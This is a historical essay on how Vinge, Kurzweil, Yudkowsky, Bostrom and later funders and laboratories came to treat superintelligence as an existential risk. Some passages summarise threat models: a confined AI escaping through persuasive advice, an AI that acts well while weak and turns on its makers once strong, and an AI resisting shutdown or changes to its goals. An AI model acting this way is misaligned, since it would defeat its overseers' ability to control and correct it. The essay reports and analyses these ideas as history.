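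If the singularity did come, Vinge wrote, human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He considered two precautions. The first was to confine the machine and use only its advice. Vinge compared the machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and the prisoner would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that led to escape. The second precaution was to build strict rules into the machine's mind. He argued that such rules would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. For the same reason, he thought that laws against the research would only ensure that someone else built such machines first.

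Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, reached a wider public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He extrapolated from the pace of technological change in general as well as from progress in hardware. In a passage that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reproduces, he claimed that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. The total would be 20,460 years if the pace doubled every decade, with the first decade at twice the 2000 pace, the second at four times, and so on through the tenth.

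An appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* gives a simple model of the growth of computing power. Let V be the speed of computation and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. His data showed faster growth, with computer power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. To account for this, he added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which shortens the doubling time. The first two equations are assumptions, because "world knowledge" has no unit of measurement, though the data on computer speed are real.

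A reference page on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky later founded, follows him in distinguishing Kurzweil's accelerating change from Vinge's unpredictable future and Good's intelligence explosion. People who expect steady acceleration can imagine adapting to machines and merging with them, as Kurzweil did. A sudden explosion would leave no time for either, and much would then depend on the goals of the first superintelligence.

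### The old argument: a greater mind will be a better one

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he came across Vinge's idea in a library copy of *True Names*. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropian list, along with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky 1996).

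The essay opens with the question, as worded in the 2001 version, "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" Suppose that researchers thinking at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are AIs running on those computers, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this long before infinity, and the calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought and that nobody has to wait for a factory to be built. Still, it shows why Yudkowsky expected the change to be abrupt.

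A few days later Yudkowsky posted *Interim purpose* (1996), a discussion with a correspondent, Tim Freeman. Freeman thought the goal should be to maximize the probability of reaching the Singularity rather than speed, because the suffering in the meantime was small compared with what humanity would lose if it never got there. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most probable one, since humanity might not last long. Freeman also worried that people whom medicine revived in the far future would be mere pets. Yudkowsky replied that the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would be ethical, and that he was "more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow".

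By 1997 he had an argument for this certainty, and he reconstructed that argument eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *That Tiny Note of Discord*. Either some things are truly right or nothing is. If some things are, a superintelligence will be smart enough to discover them, and will do them. If nothing is right, it does not matter what anyone builds, so that possibility can be ignored. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do if anything is.

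The weak step is the claim that a superintelligence will do what it discovers to be right. The younger Yudkowsky assumed that a moral truth would compel every mind that understood it.

While Yudkowsky held this view, the prospect of human extinction did not change his plans. In the 1998 message he still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He wrote that humanity would die sooner or later anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. His commitment to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of such outcomes were 0% or 90%. He could accept a high probability of extinction without dread because he believed that whatever replaced humanity would be better.

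In a 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent minds. Yudkowsky's reply, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), described how an AI might improve itself by writing more efficient code, which would make it more intelligent and so able to write better code still. As with Good's explosion, whether the process took off or stalled would depend on whether the gains shrank. Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right, since all humans have roughly similar intelligence and this might mark a natural barrier. But people cannot redesign their own brains, so he thought the similarity was weak evidence about a machine that could. He guessed that an AI would get stuck below human level for a time and then shoot past it.

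### An institute to win a race

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky called for a non-profit organisation to build a self-improving AI. He already feared human extinction, but he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to cause it. He believed a superintelligence could prevent this, so he wanted the AI built by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

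Yudkowsky said that he was not projecting the future but "describing how to change it", which is close to how sociologists define a performative expectation. His plan included recruiting wealthy supporters in Silicon Valley, attracting open-source programmers and avoiding the notice of politicians. It called for one or two full-time developers at first and perhaps a couple of dozen staff later. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000 with money from a supporter, Brian Atkins. Later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and their colleagues described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

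### The new argument: intelligence and goals are independent

The change began in 2000, when Yudkowsky considered the minor question, as he saw it, of whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. By his own logic nothing would matter in that case, but he felt he owed an answer to Atkins, who was paying for the work and would presumably rather not die. So he began to plan a fallback morality that programmers would have to write into the AI in case it did not find one for itself.

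This made him think about AI morality as an engineering problem for the first time, and led him to write *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defines Friendly AI as AI whose actions, on the whole, benefit humans and humanity.

One of the book's main themes was that an AI need not have human psychology. Evolution made people selfish and vengeful, and a machine that did not evolve would have no reason to resent its makers. In 2001 this was mostly reassuring. But kindness evolved too, so a machine would have no reason to be kind either unless someone built it that way.

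For some time Yudkowsky treated Friendly AI as insurance against an unlikely case and kept the rest of his plan. He dropped the idea of an open-source project but still meant to start writing code once the Institute had enough money. He repeated the usual arguments against restricting technology. Later he thought he had kept the plan because he revised his views in small steps, none large enough to make him abandon it.

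In a February 2002 message to the Extropian list, Yudkowsky explained that a machine might not correct a bad goal because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already has. Suppose its only goal is to make paperclips, an example Bostrom used in 2003. If it considers adopting human welfare as a goal instead, it will predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips and reject it. Greater intelligence would only make this prediction more accurate. Yudkowsky feared that a machine without some extra design feature would keep its goals permanently, even if people considered them "boring and stupid and wrong".

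In late 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky looked again at his 1997 proposals and worked out what the AI he had proposed would have done, as he described in his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. By then he thought of intelligence as optimisation, a process that steers the world towards some target, whatever that target is. Few possible targets would leave people alive and well, so he could not expect to hit one by accident. He had also treated the future as something that could not be lost. Now he accepted that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons or intentions, and that he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI.

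Bostrom later named the new view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Philosophers who disagree usually hold that understanding a moral truth gives any rational being a reason to act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence might correct its own goals, as Yudkowsky had first hoped. Nobody could test this without a superintelligence. The case of a clever, well-informed person who knowingly does wrong is only partial evidence against these philosophers, since such a person may be irrational.

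Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that a dangerous superintelligence is possible. To conclude that one is likely, Yudkowsky also had to claim that good goals are rare and that builders would probably fail to instil them. The second claim depends on how people build the machine. Choosing goals at random would almost certainly produce bad ones, but engineers do not choose at random, and how reliably they could instil the goals they want was an open question in 2002.

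Yudkowsky next tried to define the right goal for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed, roughly, that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He joked that the text would be out of date by late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight", then added that the insight had taken two days.

### Joy and Bostrom

The fear also reached people with no connection to the Extropians. In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and been surprised at how seriously Kurzweil took the idea of merging with robots. Joy had expected computers to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that the pace could continue until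 2030 and make them a million times more powerful. He worried about robots, genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology, all of which might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse these technologies. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up certain kinds of knowledge.

Many technologists discussed the essay, but few accepted its proposal. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but argued that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and drive the research underground. He supported only narrow limits, such as a ban on nanomachines that can reproduce in the wild. John Seely Brown, the former director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and his co-author Paul Duguid replied that Joy had treated society as a bystander. They noted that public opposition had already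 slowed genetically modified crops and could slow other technologies too. The Extropians already had an objection in Vinge's argument that a ban would hand the technology to someone else.

Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, defined existential risk in a 2002 paper. He argued that humanity has usually learned to handle risks by trial and error, but cannot learn this way from a disaster that ends humanity. In one of his examples, a badly programmed superintelligence is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. This figure was a personal judgment covering every cause, with no time limit, so it is not directly comparable with later estimates for AI alone.

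### Why people who wanted so much came to fear losing it

The Extropians expected unlimited lifespans and the settlement of the universe, so they had more to lose from an AI disaster than people who expected only slightly better software. A disaster that killed everyone alive would also end any chance of that future. The Extropians already believed that superintelligence was possible, might come within their lifetimes and would be powerful enough to remake the world, so to become afraid they only had to stop believing that it would be good.

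The size of the imagined future also made speed seem less important than safety. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, ten million years is one per cent of that future. The calculation assumes that people who do not yet exist matter as much as people alive now, which many philosophers reject. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, and who hopes AI will cure ageing, has a much stronger reason to hurry.

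Freeman had made nearly the same point to Yudkowsky in 1996, when he argued that the probability of reaching the Singularity mattered more than the speed. Both wanted to reach it, but they disagreed about whether haste helped or harmed the chances. Yudkowsky's new view of machine goals changed his answer to that question, and he became alarmed even though what he cared about had not changed.

### Evidence, money and argument

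No AI system of the period gave people much reason to fear AI. In 1999 Yudkowsky still considered Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from around 1980, the best existing example of a self-improving AI. He used the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how strong a machine might be if it combined brute calculation with human insight, but he learned nothing from it about what such a machine would want. The technical news that influenced opinion, as in Joy's case, was about hardware, and it affected how soon people expected the danger.

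Money also explains little of the change, because little money was involved. Yudkowsky gave his debt to Atkins as a reason to spend time on the question he considered in 2000, but he had already thought of the question, and he did not describe any pressure from Atkins. Concern for status would have discouraged the change, since he had publicly founded an institute to build the kind of AI he now thought too dangerous to build. He also recalled that people who admitted they were not ready to write code lost standing among AI researchers, and he gave this as one of the main reasons he had not stopped sooner.

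The 2008 essays are recollections, and people tend to reshape their past expectations, as the xenotransplantation researchers did. But his messages from the 1990s survive, and they match his account on the main points, including his haste and his certainty that the Powers would be ethical. They cannot confirm what he felt in late 2002, or whether his change of mind came as a single realisation or only seemed that way afterwards.

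The shift from hope to fear therefore seems to have come mostly from argument among people who knew one another. The list had brought together people who had read Vinge and Moravec and were willing to spend evenings on questions that universities mostly ignored. Bostrom's warning about a badly programmed superintelligence had appeared months before Yudkowsky's reversal. Such a group can work out the consequences of an idea quickly, but its members have little reason to question the assumptions they share, which here included the belief that superintelligence would come soon. Yudkowsky's fear of imminent nanotechnological war, which had made AI seem so urgent, came from the same circle, and no such war occurred.

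The group did not fully adopt the fears of its most alarmed members, though. The 2003 version of its principles, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, was more modest than the earlier text but still optimistic. It renamed "boundless expansion" as "perpetual progress" and promised an "open-ended" lifespan instead of an unlimited one. Vinge had described both the hope and the danger from the start, and in his 2005 talk to the USENIX conference he presented the Singularity, "the scenario I've been peddling for a long time", as one of several possible futures.

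### Religious and political readings

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had followed the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In that writing, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect a new one to replace it soon, where they will live forever in purified bodies. In the AI version, machines bring about the new world, and an uploaded mind takes the place of the resurrected body. Geraci also suggested that such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

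The evidence for the resemblance to religion is strong. In a 1998 message, Yudkowsky looked forward to a "Final Dawn" that would give meaning to the dead. Some Extropians noticed the resemblance themselves. A December 1996 thread on their mailing list was titled "Singularity-worship", and one contributor admitted to an "unjustified but probable faith" in what the Powers could do.

Kurzweil replied to such comparisons that his expectations rested on understanding, not faith. More's principles rejected faith because it encourages people to wait for an outside force to save them. This is a fair description of the ideal, though members did not always live up to it. A better reply is that a forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be correct. The resemblance may help explain why people find the forecast appealing, but it does not settle whether computers will surpass people. Geraci's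 pattern also fits Yudkowsky's early views better than his later ones. In 1996 he thought salvation was certain, but by 2002 he thought that even good people who did everything they were supposed to do could lose everything.

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, has traced how the politics of transhumanist stories about the future changed. The early Extropians imagined limitless growth driven by free individuals and markets. Later transhumanists, Bostrom above all, imagined a threatened species that needed foresight and coordination to survive. They still envisioned a vast posthuman future, but now as something humanity might lose. This reading explains how transhumanists could take up the language of risk without giving up their hopes. It fits Bostrom better than Yudkowsky, who kept his distrust of government regulation long after he began to worry about AI. Vinge had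 also written about human extinction already in 1993, when the Extropians were at their most exuberant.

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, makes a harsher criticism in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He sees the Singularity as a fusion of religion and technophilia, and he objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts nuclear war in the same category as a fair, sustainable society that stops advancing technologically. Bostrom's definition does count permanent stagnation as a disaster, and people who do not share his hopes for a posthuman future have no reason to agree. But they can still fear a machine that kills everyone, since extinction would end the fair and sustainable society too.

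## 2006 to 2021: concern about AI gains money, prestige and a place in laboratories

In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he knew from the Extropian mailing list, became its most prolific writer. At the time, few people outside their circle had heard the argument that a superintelligence might kill everyone because of the goals its builders gave it. By 2021 people who took that argument seriously had founded three of the organisations training the most capable models, and a foundation backed by a Facebook co-founder was funding research on the danger.

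Technical results, money or prestige (the support of respected people) could have caused this growth. The table lists the main events beside the state of the technology and gives a judgment of what came first in each case.

| Year | Event | State of the technology | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | LessWrong opens | Neural networks still out of favour | Argument among friends |
| 2010 | DeepMind opens in London | No breakthrough yet | Conviction, then money |
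| 2012 | Holden Karnofsky declines to back the Singularity Institute | A neural network wins an image-recognition contest months later | Lack of prestige |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Programs learn to play Atari games | Prestige |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's grant | Image recognition improving fast | Money, then prestige, then more money |
| December 2015 | OpenAI opens | Google owns DeepMind | Rivalry and money |
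| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority | AlphaGo beats a Go champion | Prestige |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra forecasts transformative AI | Scaling laws and GPT-3 | Results |
| 2021 | Anthropic opens | GPT-3 | Results, then money |

### From a blog to a laboratory

Yudkowsky's essays were mostly about how to reason well. In 2009 he moved them to a new forum, LessWrong, where readers who came for advice on avoiding bias also found his arguments about AI. Many of these readers joined effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Bostrom had calculated that a small reduction in existential risk was worth a very long delay in technological development, and a donor who accepts this will prefer preventing extinction to almost any other cause.

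Holden Karnofsky met these people in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to find charities with proven results. He wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think giving to the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Institute, tried to persuade him. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn cited a Google developer who had told an Oxford conference that anyone building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" Tallinn also hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour went off course.

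The Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, also helped people who wanted to build AI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, spoke there in 2010. They met the investor Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's main donors, who became an early backer of DeepMind, the company they founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. Tallinn and Elon Musk invested too. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century.

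DeepMind had no notable results when it raised this money. Its founders and backers already expected human-level AI, and people who worried about AI had helped bring them together. In 2023 Sam Altman, by then the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took general AI seriously. Warnings about a technology can speed up its development, as Brown had suggested about the Human Genome Project.

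### Karnofsky's objections

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. Even if the Institute designed a superintelligence with goals it believed it had proved harmless, and a hundred of the world's ablest people checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a comment that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still prove systems secure and then find a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security.

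Karnofsky thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An "agent" would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Programmers can separate these two steps in almost all software, so he thought they could leave out the second. He complained that the Institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

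He also thought the Institute was badly run, and concluded that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Institute and later wrote his history of AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, generally agreed that the complaints were either right or not yet clearly answered.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool does not make it much easier to get its underlying mathematics right. Another commenter pointed out that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it could unknowingly do great harm. A systems administrator said that in ordinary office automation, he writes a program that answers a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers are reliable.

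AI companies have since turned chatbots into agents in much the same way, so the administrator predicted what people would build better than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky had conceded that someone might release an agent to gain power, but he argued that such a person would ignore the Institute's safety theory and that security measures would be more useful.

### *Superintelligence* and the survey behind it

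Bostrom, by then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He restated in academic form many of Yudkowsky's arguments, including the orthogonality thesis. He also argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn against its makers once it is strong. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Fisher and Severini note that Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates all endorsed it.

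They also point out that Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts. He had helped to run the main one. For that survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups between late 2012 and mid-2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person.

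| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
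| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

The figures in the last column are conditional on such AI existing at some point. In the whole sample, 18 of the 31 percentage points were for an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe. Respondents gave a median 75% chance that AI far better than humans at most professions would follow within thirty years. Among the most-cited authors, the median was 50%.

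People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the answers. They had joined a movement that considers the goal achievable, and many were at a conference on its risks that Müller and Bostrom had organised. Their answers made the overall median ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked AI research in 1965, refused to take part, writing that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show what the rest believed.

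The survey is still informative about technical researchers. The most-cited researchers put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8% on average, which is high for people with little professional reason to exaggerate it. But only 29 of them answered, and they were self-selected, so their answers could not be taken as the view of the field. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) nevertheless said that AI scientists "strongly expect" high-level machine intelligence this century, citing a survey of the top-cited living researchers.

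The respondents seem to have paid little attention to a recent change in the technology. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Allowed five guesses per photograph, the network missed the right answer about 15% of the time, against 26% for the next best entry. Researchers across the field soon adopted the method, known as deep learning. Yet when Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks.

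### Puerto Rico and Musk's money

Famous people began warning about AI before most AI researchers said anything in public. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. According to a University of Nottingham blog, the film *Transcendence* prompted the article. In October Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Gates then said that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned, according to a chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019).

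Tegmark and Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it gathered about eighty people in San Juan for a long weekend, with no journalists present and a rule against repeating who had said what. Tallinn helped pay for the event, and all three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee, along with Russell and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs and the law, and one called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in that session, and Legg was on a panel with Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the fact that concern about AI risk was going mainstream.

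The conference led to an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, but signing did not require accepting any of Bostrom's arguments. Musk then gave $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that he said he agreed with all the leading AI researchers who thought safety was important. But he had voiced his fear in October and spoken at the conference before the letter appeared, so the letter was more likely an occasion for his donation than the source of his concern.

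Nearly 300 teams applied for the money, and 37 shared about $7 million. Musk's donation supplied $6 million of this, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky had developed out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. Some of the money went to people who already shared the worry, including a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. AI Impacts, which began its repeated surveys of AI authors the next year, received $49,310, according to Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015). Other grants paid for work on subjects such as AI-driven weapons and explaining AI decisions to people.

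Open Philanthropy published its reservations about the grants. The Future of Life Institute was both its partner and an applicant for its money, and had given the impression that there were more very strong proposals than Open Philanthropy found when it read them. Some leading institutions withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the sums were too small to justify the paperwork. Deep learning was producing most of the progress in AI but was "somewhat under-represented" among the projects, so the first public grants for AI safety went disproportionately to people who did not work on it.

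### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky reasoned that a subject this important must have qualified experts. Few of them endorsed the Singularity Institute, so he supposed that they had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to state. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, explains how he lost confidence in this reasoning.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he began to meet people who worked in machine learning. Many of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the danger or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious, and they often had no concrete reason for dismissing it. Experts' silence is very little evidence against a claim when they would have kept quiet even if they believed it.

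Karnofsky said the reception of *Superintelligence* changed his views most dramatically. He had skimmed the book before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a real problem in giving AI the right goals, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. He saw no researcher make the argument he had made himself about tools and agents. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After the Puerto Rico conference, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

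Progress in AI also influenced Karnofsky, though less. He learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also saw that people might be unable to inspect how a deep learning system reached its conclusions, which his idea of a safe tool required them to be able to do.

The book contained little new evidence about AI, so the change depended heavily on who had spoken up and who had stayed silent. This was partly reasonable, because a bestseller is a prominent target for critics, and their failure to refute it was more informative than their earlier silence. But it showed only that a good refutation was missing, which is much weaker than showing that the danger is likely. Praise from public figures was even weaker evidence, since most of them could not check the argument.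 Karnofsky also acknowledged that he had come to think more highly of effective altruists, which made him more inclined to think their arguments sound. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a shorter account of the same reversal.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a larger "bet" that year than any of Open Philanthropy's other causes. He saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving within twenty years, using the term as he defined it in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

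Two months earlier DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Two years before the match Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, had guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player. AlphaGo's win surprised many people, but it cannot have caused Karnofsky's reversal, because he already regarded the risk as real by early 2015.

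### Prestigious commentators

Before finishing a thesis on AI hype, Galanos questioned whether the people who made fear of AI respectable knew much about AI. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) lists warnings from 2014 to 2018 in chronological order and traces them into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Its leading examples of "expanding experts", people with undeniable achievements in one field who speak about another, are Hawking and Musk. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended that governments bring them in. In a talk that year, *AI hype and experts* (Galanos, 2019), Galanos added that Bostrom's book rests on suspicious data about expertise.

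The press coverage fits this account. Fortune (2015) opened its report on the 37 grants with Hawking, Gates and Musk, and mentioned the researchers afterwards. The survey data also partly support Galanos, since attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence outnumbered the most-cited authors by more than two to one. But even the most-cited authors gave a bad outcome an average probability of 21%, and their median date was 2050.

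AI researchers were also involved from the start. Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, also co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking. Most members of the Puerto Rico organising committee were AI researchers, although journalists seeking a striking quotation were more likely to call Musk. If Karnofsky was right that no field had expertise in the distant risks of AI, programming skill would not settle who was qualified to speak. An engineer can build a neural network without knowing how governments will react to it or what a much more capable successor will do.

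The philosopher Huw Price, who had founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, defended the warnings in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) without discussing Galanos's study. He was answering commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, who wanted to set extinction aside and discuss immediate harms. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A critic would therefore have to show that the probability is very low, which doubts about Musk's knowledge of AI cannot do. But Price's principle applies only to dangers that are at least plausible, because anyone can invent a disaster of unlimited size.

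In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos later described a history of rivalry within AI research. Specialists in hand-written symbolic rules remembered the earlier collapses in funding and tended to criticise talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks had long avoided the name "AI" for fear of unrealistic expectations, but began using it again after their methods succeeded. A researcher's opinion of the danger may therefore depend partly on which camp they belong to.

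### OpenAI and the growth of funding

In December 2015 Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Earlier that year Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through Musk's lawsuit, he said that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Vinge had earlier argued that restraint would hand the technology to someone else, and Altman applied the same reasoning to Google. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so both recent progress in AI and who owned it influenced the decision to found OpenAI. Donors pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million.

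In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario had already met MIRI with Karnofsky in 2013, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and had helped review applications for Musk's grants. Daniela, who married Karnofsky, later became president of Anthropic. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disclosed this on its podcast, and also that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

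Such a small network could have quickly spread either a mistaken belief or an accurate one. The grants alone don't show which it spread, because someone who honestly feared AI would also fund trusted friends.

Safety research meanwhile became more like ordinary AI research. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only cleaning. A machine-learning researcher could work on such a problem without a view on superintelligence. That year Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, the investor who blogs as Peter (2016) wrote that one of MIRI's talks that year was a little hard to tell apart from a mainstream AI researcher's safety talk,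 and credited *Superintelligence* with much of the change.

People with no connection to the grant-makers also gave money. In 2017, donors who had grown rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

Estimates of total spending vary with what people count. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reproduced a post from February 2017, a month before the OpenAI grant, that described rapid growth in the field's funding in the three years after *Superintelligence*. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives about $9 million for 2017, $40 million for 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, the linear trend in annual totals from 2015 to 2021 is an increase of about $9.3 million a year, but it accounts for only about 42% of the variation because a few very large grants dominated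 some years.

These sums were small compared with the money going into building AI. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, about 25 times the estimated spending on all AI safety work that year.

### Scaling laws and Anthropic

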